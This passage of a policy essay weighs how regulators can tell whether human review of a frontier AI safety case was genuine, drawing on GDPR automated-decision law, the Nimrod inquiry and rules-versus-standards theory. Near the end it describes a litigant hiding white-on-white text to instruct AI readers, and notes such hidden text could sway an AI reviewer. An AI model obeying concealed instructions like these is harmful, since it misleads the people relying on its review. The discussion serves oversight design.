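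Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Current practice falls short of this. METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, in March 2026, consisted of one person working for three weeks. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site at OpenAI and couldn't query the model involved. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

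Continuous assessment could make this problem worse, because software would have to do most of the monitoring. A sensible approach would be for software to detect changes and people to re-examine the affected items. Assessors who spend years inside one company may also grow close to the colleagues they are supposed to judge, which is an argument for rotating assessors.

### Disputes about which tier applies

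A tiered test uses a rule to sort cases into tiers, then applies bright lines to each tier. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, rates an AI system from 1 to 4 by rating each stage of the system's life and taking the lowest result. If one stage gets a 2 and all the others get a 4, the system gets a 2. Once the stages have their ratings, the overall rating requires no further judgment, even though it looks like a matter of degree.

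The same is true of the invented tiers for M. Within the top tier, it is easy to establish whether people rechecked 2,995 answers and whether the regulator appointed the outside organisation. The developer's best chance of a lighter review is to argue that M belongs one row higher in the table. It might say that the capability test was unrealistically hard on M, or that "just below the threshold" should mean within 5% rather than 10%. IEC 61508 is open to a similar argument, because it separates "several" deaths from "very many" without giving a number, and each industry has to define its own categories.

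Two models with nearly identical scores could also face very different reviews if a tier boundary falls between them, and a developer might train or test its model so that it lands in the tier with less review. Adding tiers would reduce the difference in review between neighboring tiers, but would create more boundaries to argue over.

Still, a dispute over the tier is easier to manage than one over whether a finished review was good enough, because it concerns one question and the regulator can settle it before the reviewers start work. Published rulings would help later developers predict their own tiers. To discourage delay, a drafter could add: "If the developer and the regulator disagree about the tier, the higher tier applies until an independent panel decides."

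## Case-by-case tests of whether the review was real

Even under the strictest tier, a well-qualified outside reviewer could spend three months skimming M's safety case. A case-by-case test examines what the reviewer actually did. Data protection law has some of the best-developed tests of this kind, because European regulators have long had to decide whether a person made a decision or only clicked a button after a computer had made it.

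### Meaningful involvement in automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is a typical example. The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could employ a clerk to click "refuse" whenever the software recommended it, then claim that a person had decided.

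Regulators have tried to close the loophole by asking what the human reviewer contributed. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under this guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply the software's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it. According to SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems*, the Board also expects anyone who reconsiders an automated decision to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the person affected has added.

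In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only gave advice and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

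The same reasoning could apply to M's approver. Suppose an AI system summarized each of the developer's safety cases in one page and recommended approval or rejection. If the approver read only that page and nearly always agreed, the AI system would in effect be making the decisions, even though a person signed them.

The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now make most significant decisions about people automatically, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes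 the ICO's description of this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

These duties apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Parliament left that phrase largely undefined, but ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement. They could therefore replace parts of the test with fixed rules as experience builds up.

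The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Under that test, the approval of M's safety case would not count as entirely automated if the approver could have opened the document but didn't. Anyone drafting a rule for safety cases should therefore avoid phrases such as "an opportunity for human review", because a developer could meet that requirement by emailing the safety case to an approver who never reads it.

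The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what a person needs to do or have for their involvement to be meaningful:

- They review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome.
- They are able to influence the outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- They have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
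- They take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the person should apply it to every decision. The organisation should keep a record of what the person did. Final guidance was due later in 2026, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, and the ICO will use it to draw up a statutory code of practice.

Much of this is easy to apply to safety cases. An outside review that finishes after M's launch can't have influenced the decision to launch. The ICO also says that designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions, so an engineer doesn't review the AI grader's grades by writing its instructions.

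The ICO's objection to spot checks applies less well here. The ICO rejects them because each automated decision affects a particular person, and people outside the sample get no human involvement. M's 4,000 grades support a single claim, so reviewing a random sample is enough, but the objection still applies to critical items.

### How employers misjudged their own review

The ICO has also looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it reports that most of these employers believed the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions.

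One employer's tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the manager had rubber-stamped those rejections. A person would have weighed up the successful candidates' answers, so the same manager using the same tool could give some candidates a real review and others only a nominal one.

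M's biologists could easily fall into the same habit, studying the few answers the AI grader flagged as dangerous and skimming the thousands it marked harmless, where its most serious mistakes would be. A judge who asked only whether biologists took part would miss this, so it would be better to ask for their notes on answers from both groups.

These employers may have acted in good faith. Most of them thought they complied, even though the ICO had been warning against token involvement for years. That is a weakness of the test as well as of the employers, because a standard that well-meaning organisations misread will protect few people until someone investigates.

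### Human review of AI-written text

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. They are exempt if the text has been through "human review or editorial control" and "a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility", in the wording that Pinsent Masons quotes. A legal person can be a company, so the exemption doesn't require any individual to answer for the text.

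The European Commission (2026) covers this exemption in guidelines dated 20 July. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, reviewers must examine the substance of the text and check its facts, and superficial, formal or automated checks don't qualify. The public must also be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility. The publisher loses the exemption if AI materially changes the text after sign-off (Stephenson Harwood, *EU AI Act update*).

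A voluntary code of practice published in June gives publishers a way to show that they comply. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that signatories commit to having suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to making sure that a person or company holds editorial responsibility. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards.

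A policy doesn't prove that an editor followed it. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that signing the code doesn't guarantee compliance, because the authorities still decide whether a publisher has met the law.

Article 50(4) might apply to parts of a safety case. Stephenson Harwood lists public health, consumer safety and publicly debated scientific developments among the topics it covers. If M's developer had AI write a public summary of the case, the developer might have to label the summary or have someone check it. That check would cover much less than a review of the case, because a summary of a bad argument can still be accurate.

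Article 50(4) and the British rules on automated decisions both give an organisation that can't show real human review an honest alternative. The publisher can add a label, and the employer can give candidates the legal safeguards. If a developer couldn't release M at all without human-verified status, it would have a much stronger reason to exaggerate the human review in its records. A regulator could reduce that pressure by allowing limited uses of M under a safety case openly described as checked mainly by AI.

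US copyright law shows how hard case-by-case judgments can be to predict. The US Copyright Office protects AI-assisted works only to the extent that a person contributed the expression, and it decides each application on its facts. In 2023 it refused to register Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with its AI-generated parts included, although he had used at least 624 prompts. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because a person had selected and arranged the AI-generated pieces. An artist whose contribution falls between these two can fairly complain that nobody will say in advance how much is enough. Allen's effort mattered less than his lack of control over the result, and hours spent on a safety case should likewise be treated with caution as evidence that the review was real.

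### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the RAF's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister at the time of the accident, led the independent review into the loss.

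The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of Haddon-Cave's 2009 review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

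BAE Systems, a defence company, carried out the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct that later ignited the fuel, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job properly, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved.

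The customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, had a relatively junior person manage the work without adequate supervision. The team signed off the work without reading the company's reports carefully. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. It never clarified what its role involved, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

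Earlier faults in the aircraft had also been warnings. In another speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a duct ruptured on a different Nimrod. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

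People wrote this case, a second organisation accepted it and a third, nominally independent, endorsed it. With enough signatures and timesheets, it could have passed several of the bright-line tests for human review. The main problem was that nobody made sure the fire hazard was safe after somebody had noticed it and given it a number. Experiments on reviewers measure a different problem, which is how many errors they notice.

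The Nimrod review could have failed a case-by-case test that asked which reports the independent adviser had read and what had happened to each open hazard. Haddon-Cave asked these questions after the accident, when he knew which hazard mattered. Hindsight can make a reasonable review look careless, so a fair judge should concentrate on facts that would count against the review even if nothing had gone wrong. One such fact is that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, left reports unread.

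Haddon-Cave recommended shorter, more focused cases, which the ministry would write in-house and call "Risk Cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but kept the old name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). For M, a regulator could add one bright-line rule taken directly from H73: "The approver may not accept a safety case while any critical item is open or unclassified." The project team's "Tolerable" rating would have satisfied that rule, so the approver should also have to explain every change to a hazard's category made shortly before approval.

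### A checklist and the records behind it

The regulators' factors and the Nimrod case suggest that anyone judging M's safety case should look at six things. Each needs a record made during the review, because memories become unreliable once something has gone wrong.

| Factor | What the judge asks | Record that helps to prove it | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Could this reviewer recognise a serious error in this item? | Qualifications matched to each item, and results from practice cases with known flaws | Name an expert and give the work to a junior |
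| Time | Did the reviewer have long enough, before the decision? | Timestamps from the review software, and the reviewer's other assignments | Leave files open, or spread the clicks over several days |
| Access | Did the reviewer see the raw evidence? | A log of files opened, requests made and requests refused | Open every file without reading it, or make refusals by telephone |
| Power to reject | Could the reviewer stop the release, or take the findings to someone who could? | Written authority, and earlier decisions to reject or delay | Reject a few unimportant cases for show |
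| Changes made | What happened to each problem that the reviewer found? | A history linking every finding to a correction or a reason for leaving it | Insert easy mistakes so that reviewers can find and fix them |
| Dissent recorded | Did anyone disagree, and did the approver respond? | Statements in the reviewers' own words, with a copy held outside the company | Persuade people to soften their objections before writing them down |

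Any one of these records would be fairly easy to fake, but faking several that agree with one another is harder, especially if someone outside the company keeps one of them.

The judge should also look beyond the file. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never worked on them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber. For M, the equivalent would be to interview the biologist named on the form and ask which answers were hardest to grade.

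A guide from Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM, suggests recording how often human reviewers accept an AI system's output and why, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree. Such a flag is a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't show that the review was nominal. Suppose M's grader is wrong about one answer in 2,000. A biologist who carefully regraded 299 random answers would have an 86% chance of agreeing with every grade (0.9995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.86). The record would look the same if the biologist had clicked "agree" 299 times without reading. Planting a few errors among the answers would help distinguish careful review from automatic agreement.

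A lack of changes is equally ambiguous, so the judge can learn more from the doubts that reviewers considered and dismissed. A reviewer who thought seriously about line 2, the argument that M is safe enough because it very rarely gives dangerous answers, should be able to say what would have made them reject it.

### Weighing the factors

Some of these factors can make up for one another. An experienced reviewer may need less time than a novice, for example. But neither expertise nor extra time can make up for missing access. A reviewer with no power to reject may still do careful work, but then the judge has to find out whether somebody who had that power read the findings.

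Suppose a biologist spends four days regrading 299 of M's answers without seeing the AI's grades. She agrees with the AI on 287 of them. She tells the approver in writing that she can't judge the other 12, because they concern a laboratory technique outside her field. The approver doesn't reply, and the company releases M the next morning.

Her review was real, but the approval was nominal. A single verdict on the whole process would either discard four days of good work or give the approver credit for it. It would be fairer to judge the review and the approval separately, and to count the case as human-verified only if both pass. The developer could then keep the 287 grades, find someone to judge the remaining 12 answers, and ask the approver to decide again.

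### Which version the reviewer approved

Even a real review may not protect anyone if the organisation then uses a different document. In 2026 a Florida lawyer filed a petition containing invented and misdescribed court decisions. He said that AI software normally researched and wrote his first drafts, and he then verified every citation. This time, he said, he had checked the citations and removed the false ones, but had made his final edits to the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft.

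In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal held that a lawyer's explanation did not excuse him and referred him to the state bar. The judges called his account of the checking "alleged", with good reason, since he gave it after they had caught him. A dated record tying his checks to a particular draft would have made the account much easier to test.

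The corrected draft was seriously flawed too, because it left out settled law, going back to at least 1979, under which the court had no jurisdiction to hear the petition. Checking each citation in a draft can't reveal missing authority. The lawyer's mix-up explains how the false citations reached the court, but he would have filed a misleading petition even if he had picked the right file.

M's developer could make the same mistake with much more at stake. A reviewer might approve version 12 of the safety case while the company releases M under version 13, in which an AI assistant has made supposedly minor edits to the section on filters. Engineers could also have retrained M after the biologists graded its answers.

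Hopkins recommends tying approval to a specific version so that later changes are visible. Software can do this with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters a single character in the file, the hash will almost certainly change. A suitable clause might read: "The approver's statement must give the hash of every file reviewed, including the safety case, the test results, the model weights and the filter settings. If any of these files changes before release, a person must review the change and record which critical items depend on it."

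Under this clause, a corrected spelling mistake would need a quick look but wouldn't cancel three months of work. Someone would still have to judge which changes matter, as publishers do under Article 50(4). The regulator should hold a copy of the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could replace both the approved files and their hashes.

Matching files don't guarantee that people and AI systems read the same thing. Hopkins describes a litigant in Connecticut who put tiny white text on a white background in court filings, mostly to instruct any AI system reading them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the matter. But if M's developer used an AI reviewer alongside its human ones, hidden text in the safety case could influence the AI without any person seeing it, and the hash would still be correct. The human reviewers should be able to inspect the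 exact text the AI received.

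## Choosing between predictability and fairness

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. Under a rule, such as "People must regrade 299 answers", a developer knows what counts as enough before it starts its review. Under a standard, such as "The review must be adequate", someone decides what is required only when there is a case to judge. Standards in this sense are unrelated to engineering standards such as DO-178C. Bright-line tests are rules, and case-by-case tests are standards. Tiered tests are mostly rules, with some judgment in assigning the tier.

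### What rules cost and what they miss

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to write because, to arrive at a figure like 299, a regulator has to pick an error rate, do the statistics and defend the result against objections. Standards usually cost more to use because each developer has to work out what "adequate" means, and each judge has to do so again afterwards. The cost of writing arises once and the cost of use recurs in every case, so a rule becomes better value as similar cases accumulate.

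Rules can also change what developers do, because developers are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A developer that regraded 100 answers before releasing a model, and learns a year later that this wasn't enough, can't go back and do more review before the release.

Kaplow also distinguishes whether a law gets its content before or after people act from how detailed that content is. A signature rule is fixed in advance and very simple, but a regulator could also fix in advance a long rule about who must check which items against which records. Some of the unfairness that people blame on rules being fixed in advance therefore comes from the rules being simple.

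Adding detail to a rule can't remove all of its unfairness, and Schauer (1991) explains why in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. A rule is a generalisation that stands in for some purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some responsible 15-year-olds (it is over-inclusive) and allows some reckless adults to drive (it is under-inclusive). Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when written may fit badly in a situation that nobody had imagined.

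According to Schauer, officials are following a rule only if they apply it even when it gives the wrong result. Otherwise they are using a rule of thumb. DeCew explains in a review of Schauer's book that he does not consider a rule defective just because it is over- or under-inclusive, though a bad result raises the question of whether to revise it. If a regulator waived the signature whenever a review looked good, developers could no longer be sure what would happen if they didn't have one.

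Schauer calls the middle way "rule-sensitive particularism": the official makes the best decision in each case, but counts the value of having a rule as one of the considerations. For example, a regulator might excuse one careful developer's missing signature after considering whether other developers would then stop signing.

Extending a rule to cases its wording doesn't cover is more controversial than excusing cases that it does. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. The staff seem to claim little authority by admitting a well-behaved guide dog and more by stretching the sign to exclude bears and pigs, although he warns that this impression depends on which misuse of power one fears more. Excusing a missing signature after a careful review is like admitting the guide dog. Failing a developer whose officer signed without reading is like excluding the bear, and the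 developer can complain that it did exactly what the rule required. But this is the correction that protects the public, so a regulator who wants the power to make it should say so in the rule.

### Three developers, one safety case

Suppose three developers have each built a model like M and written the same 40-item safety case, with 12 critical items. The case has two serious flaws. First, the faulty grading script from the inventory makes the reported rate of two usable answers in 4,000 too low. Second, line 2, the argument that M is safe enough if it almost never helps anyone make a biological weapon, doesn't account for people who keep asking. Even at the reported rate of one in 2,000, someone who asked 2,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one usable answer.

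At Developer A, a large company, a manager from another team reads all 40 items in eight hours, or 12 minutes each, and signs the case. He doesn't open any code and finds neither flaw.

Developer B has 20 employees. Two who had no part in writing the case spend 60 hours on the 12 critical items. One of them, a biologist, regrades 299 answers without seeing the AI's grades. The two trace the results back to the grading script, find both flaws and get the company to correct them. An AI system checks the other 28 items.

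Developer C hires outside reviewers for four person-months, or about 600 hours. They read all 40 items as written, examine the argument in detail, and notice the problem with people who keep asking. But they never read the evaluation code, so they accept the count of usable answers.

Nobody at B or C signs anything. Passing B would be fair because its reviewers had a reasonable chance of finding both flaws. A should fail. C should also fail for now, however good its outsiders were, because nobody could have found the faulty script by thinking about the argument.

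For the tiered test, suppose M scored just below its developer's danger threshold. Under the invented tiers from earlier, a separately managed department with access to the raw results and code must then check every critical item, and people must regrade 299 answers.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passes, undeserved | Fails, undeserved | Fails, deserved but for the wrong reason |
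| People check every item | Passes, undeserved | Fails, undeserved | Passes, undeserved |
| Tiered | Fails, deserved | Fails, undeserved but understandable | Fails, deserved |
| Case-by-case | Fails, deserved | Probably passes, deserved | Probably fails, deserved |

The signature rule looks slightly better here than it is, because B and C would sign once they heard about it, and all three would then pass. The every-item rule gets all three wrong, because it counts 12 minutes of reading as a check but penalises B for leaving minor items to software.

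B fails the tiered test only because a company of 20 people has no department with separate management. The test requires separate management because colleagues may keep quiet about bad news. B's reviewers spoke up, but the regulator couldn't have known in advance that they would.

Judging case by case gives the fairest results, but they are only probable. A judge impressed by 600 hours of outside work might pass C. But a good judge might notice that nobody at B read the script shared by M's three filter tests, a script the inventory added to the things a person has to check. The judge could then pass B on condition that a person read it, which might take an afternoon.

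A more detailed rule would do nearly as well. If it combined two of the clauses suggested earlier, on tracing every critical item and regrading 299 answers, A and C would fail, B would pass, and all three could have predicted their results. For these developers, the extra detail makes the rule fairer without making it less predictable. But unless the drafter had thought of shared scripts, B would pass without anyone reading the script behind the filter tests.

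### Stakes, numbers and expertise

How much a regulator should pay for the judge's extra accuracy depends on the circumstances. Some invented figures show how. Suppose the detailed rule costs $3 million to write. Judging a case individually costs $200,000 more than checking it against the rule, including the developer's legal advice. And for every 100 cases, the rule wrongly passes five more than an expert judge would. If the rule lasts for *n* cases and each wrong pass costs *W* million dollars, the rule costs this much more than the judge, in millions:

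3 − 0.2*n* + 0.05*nW*

If the result is negative, the rule is cheaper. A novice judge may be less accurate than the rule, so the last two rows of the table assume that a novice wrongly passes two more cases per 100 than the rule does.

| Cases during the rule's life | Cost of a wrong pass | Judge | Cheaper test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 million | Expert | Case-by-case | $1.5 million |
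| 100 | $1 million | Expert | Detailed rule | $12 million |
| 10 | $100 million | Expert | Case-by-case | $51 million |
| 100 | $100 million | Expert | Case-by-case | $483 million |
| 10 | $100 million | Novice | Detailed rule | $19 million |
| 100 | $100 million | Novice | Detailed rule | $217 million |

The number of cases affects the choice only if a wrong pass costs $4 million or less. Above that, the expert judge is always the better choice. That threshold is low. If only one wrong pass in 100 led to $1 billion of damage, the average cost of a wrong pass would still be $10 million.

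These sums leave out wrong failures, such as B's under the tiered test, and counting them would usually favour the judge. They also leave out the better reviews that developers might carry out if they knew the target in advance, which would favour the rule. How people respond to a target is partly a matter of psychology. A biologist told to regrade 299 answers may well stop there even if the last few look odd. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) revisits the choice between rules and standards from a psychological perspective.

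The last two rows of the table should worry AI regulators most, because few of them have judged many safety cases. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) nevertheless recommend starting mainly with high-level principles for frontier AI, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and moving towards specific rules over time. Meanwhile, they say, regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build expertise.

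This advice rests on seven stated assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise and that they are still better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The second is plausible, because it is easier to notice that C's outsiders never opened the code than to foresee every way a review might go wrong. But a novice has to know to ask about the code, so a regulator with little experience should at least give its judges a list of questions. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes their assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

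They wrote mainly about what developers should do to make AI safe, but some parts of reviewing a safety case are better understood than that. They also think the right level of detail can vary between requirements, and suggest asking how well people understand the risk and whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it. It is fairly clear how to regrade M's answers, so a regulator could make random sampling and blind grading a rule now. Nobody has a comparable procedure for judging whether line 2 is a good argument, so a judge should assess how reviewers tested it.

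American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. According to Schuett and colleagues, the regulator began with specific requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. They also note that the first nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than the industry did, because the US military had developed it, whereas AI regulators know less than the companies. The nuclear example is a warning against letting detailed rules pile up, but it doesn't show that an AI regulator should avoid writing any.

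Power, as well as expertise, is a reason to care who decides. Schauer thinks people often overstate the predictability argument for rules, and he is more interested in how rules allocate power. A case-by-case test gives power to whoever judges the case. If the same official judges the same five companies every year, the companies may learn to argue in ways that suit that official, and the official may come to trust them too much. Companies can also game rules, and Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example.

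### Small developers and equal protection

The tiered test failed B because of B's size, which raises the question of whether small developers should get easier rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues that frontier safety requirements should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and be proportionate to capabilities and risks. He wants to spare startups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so he speaks for an interested party, though the duties he proposes would apply to OpenAI.

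Wealthier AI developers usually have the more dangerous models, because the most capable models are expensive to build, but there are exceptions. B's model scored just below the danger threshold, and someone who used it to make a weapon could do as much harm as someone who used A's. B's having only 20 employees does not make the public any safer. It makes sense to exempt a small developer whose model can do little harm, but the reason for the exemption is the model, so a large developer with an equally harmless model should be exempt too.

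Requiring less checking from small firms would weaken the evidence. If B had to regrade only 30 answers instead of 299, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about 10%. As many as 400 of the 3,998 answers that the grader marked harmless could then be usable.

The burden on small firms is still real. B's 60 hours might cost $12,000 at $200 an hour, but the cheapest of the outside audits described earlier would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. If B's annual revenue is $5 million, that audit would take 6% to 12% of it. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the level above which Illinois requires audits, the share is about 0.1%.

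Uncertainty is also harder on small firms, as Langer and colleagues warned. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle it, but a vague test could lead a firm like B to pay for far more review than it needs or to give up on the model. This is a good reason for fixed rules to cover as much as possible of what small firms must do, even where large firms face a judge.

A regulator could also keep the amount of checking the same and share the cost. It could keep a pool of reviewers and assign them to small developers whose models fell into the higher tiers. Twenty audits a year at $300,000 each would cost $6 million. If five developers with revenue above $500 million shared that equally, each would pay $1.2 million, or less than 0.25% of its revenue. They might object to subsidising competitors, in which case taxpayers could pay instead. Either way, B would neither choose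 nor pay its reviewer, which would resolve the problem with using B's own staff under the tiered test.

### Ways to combine the tests

A regulator can combine fixed steps with judgment. The four common ways of doing so differ in what happens to developers who take the steps and to those who don't.

| Combination | If the developer takes every fixed step | If the developer misses a step | Mistakes it can correct |
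|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum plus factors | A judge still weighs the quality of the review | Fails | Wrong passes |
| Presumption that the regulator can rebut | Passes unless the regulator shows that the review was inadequate | Has to show that its review was adequate | Wrong passes and wrong failures |
| Safe harbour | Passes, and nobody can reopen the question | A judge weighs the quality of the review | Wrong failures |
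| Comply or explain | Passes | Publishes its reasons, which the regulator accepts or rejects | Wrong failures |

The most cautious option is to require a fixed minimum and then weigh other factors. This would stop a developer from passing by meeting the minimum without thinking, but a developer that met it would still not know whether its review was sufficient. The minimum also has to be right, because an otherwise good review that falls short of it fails.

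A safe harbour gives developers the most certainty, because they know that taking the listed steps is enough. It suits low tiers, where wrongly passing a safety case would do little harm. It would be dangerous for M, because a developer could design a nominal review that satisfies the list, and the regulator could do nothing about it.

Comply-or-explain helps when a rule fits unusual firms badly. B could explain that it has no separate department and that its reviewers may report directly to the regulator. IEC 61508 similarly lets a developer use a less independent assessor and record its reasons. But someone has to read the explanations and be willing to reject bad ones. Comply-or-explain also does nothing about a developer that complies only on paper.

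For a model as dangerous as M, a presumption is probably the best of the four. Schauer thinks the legal systems we know best already treat rules much like this, giving them real weight but letting strong enough reasons override them. Similarly, authorities in the EU presume that a company has met a legal requirement if it follows the corresponding technical standard from an appointed body. Schuett and colleagues note that regulators can keep the power to decide which standards create that presumption.

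The presumption in the early draft of California's SB 813 would have been much harder to rebut, because an injured person would have had to do it in court, after the harm. A regulator that holds the records and acts before release is in a far better position. A clause for M might read:

1. The regulator must presume that a safety case is human-verified if the developer shows that:
   - a person as independent of the author as the tier requires has checked every critical item and traced it to raw records or to work that a person has already checked;
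   - the same person has checked any tool or assumption shared by items that would be critical if they failed together;
   - people have regraded at least 299 AI-graded answers, which the regulator selected, without seeing the AI's grades;
   - the approver has signed a statement of what the reviewers examined, what they could not verify and which files they reviewed.
2. The regulator may rebut the presumption within 30 days of receiving the records. To do so, it must name an item and show that the reviewer could not have found a serious error in it, or did not look for one. The developer may not release the model during this period.
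3. After 30 days, the regulator may rebut the presumption only if the records were false or incomplete.
4. A developer that has missed a step may still show that its review was at least as likely to find serious errors. The developer has the burden of proof.
5. If the regulator rejects the review of one item, the developer may have that item reviewed again. The rest of the review stands.

A would get no presumption and would struggle to show that 12 minutes an item was as good as the listed steps. C would miss the first step because its outsiders never looked at the code. Under the last paragraph, C could keep the outsiders' four months of work on the argument, but it would still need an approver to sign and someone to trace the results and regrade the answers. B would have to sign its case, have someone read the shared script, and either borrow a reviewer from the pool or argue that its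 own staff were free to report bad news.

Developer D is the harder test of the clause. Its reviewers open every file and record a verdict on each item, but read almost nothing. D has the records to claim the presumption. But the regulator selects the answers for regrading, so it can include a few whose correct grades it already knows. If D's biologist confirms several wrong grades, the regulator has specific evidence against that part of the review.

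All this takes staff, because if nobody at the regulator examines the records within 30 days, the presumption becomes a safe harbour and D passes. A regulator with 20 cases a year and enough people to examine five of them properly should choose some of the five at random, so that no developer can count on avoiding examination. Its published reasons for accepting or rejecting each review would help later developers, including small ones, predict what it will accept. If several of those decisions depended on the same fault, the regulator could add a check for it to the list of fixed steps.
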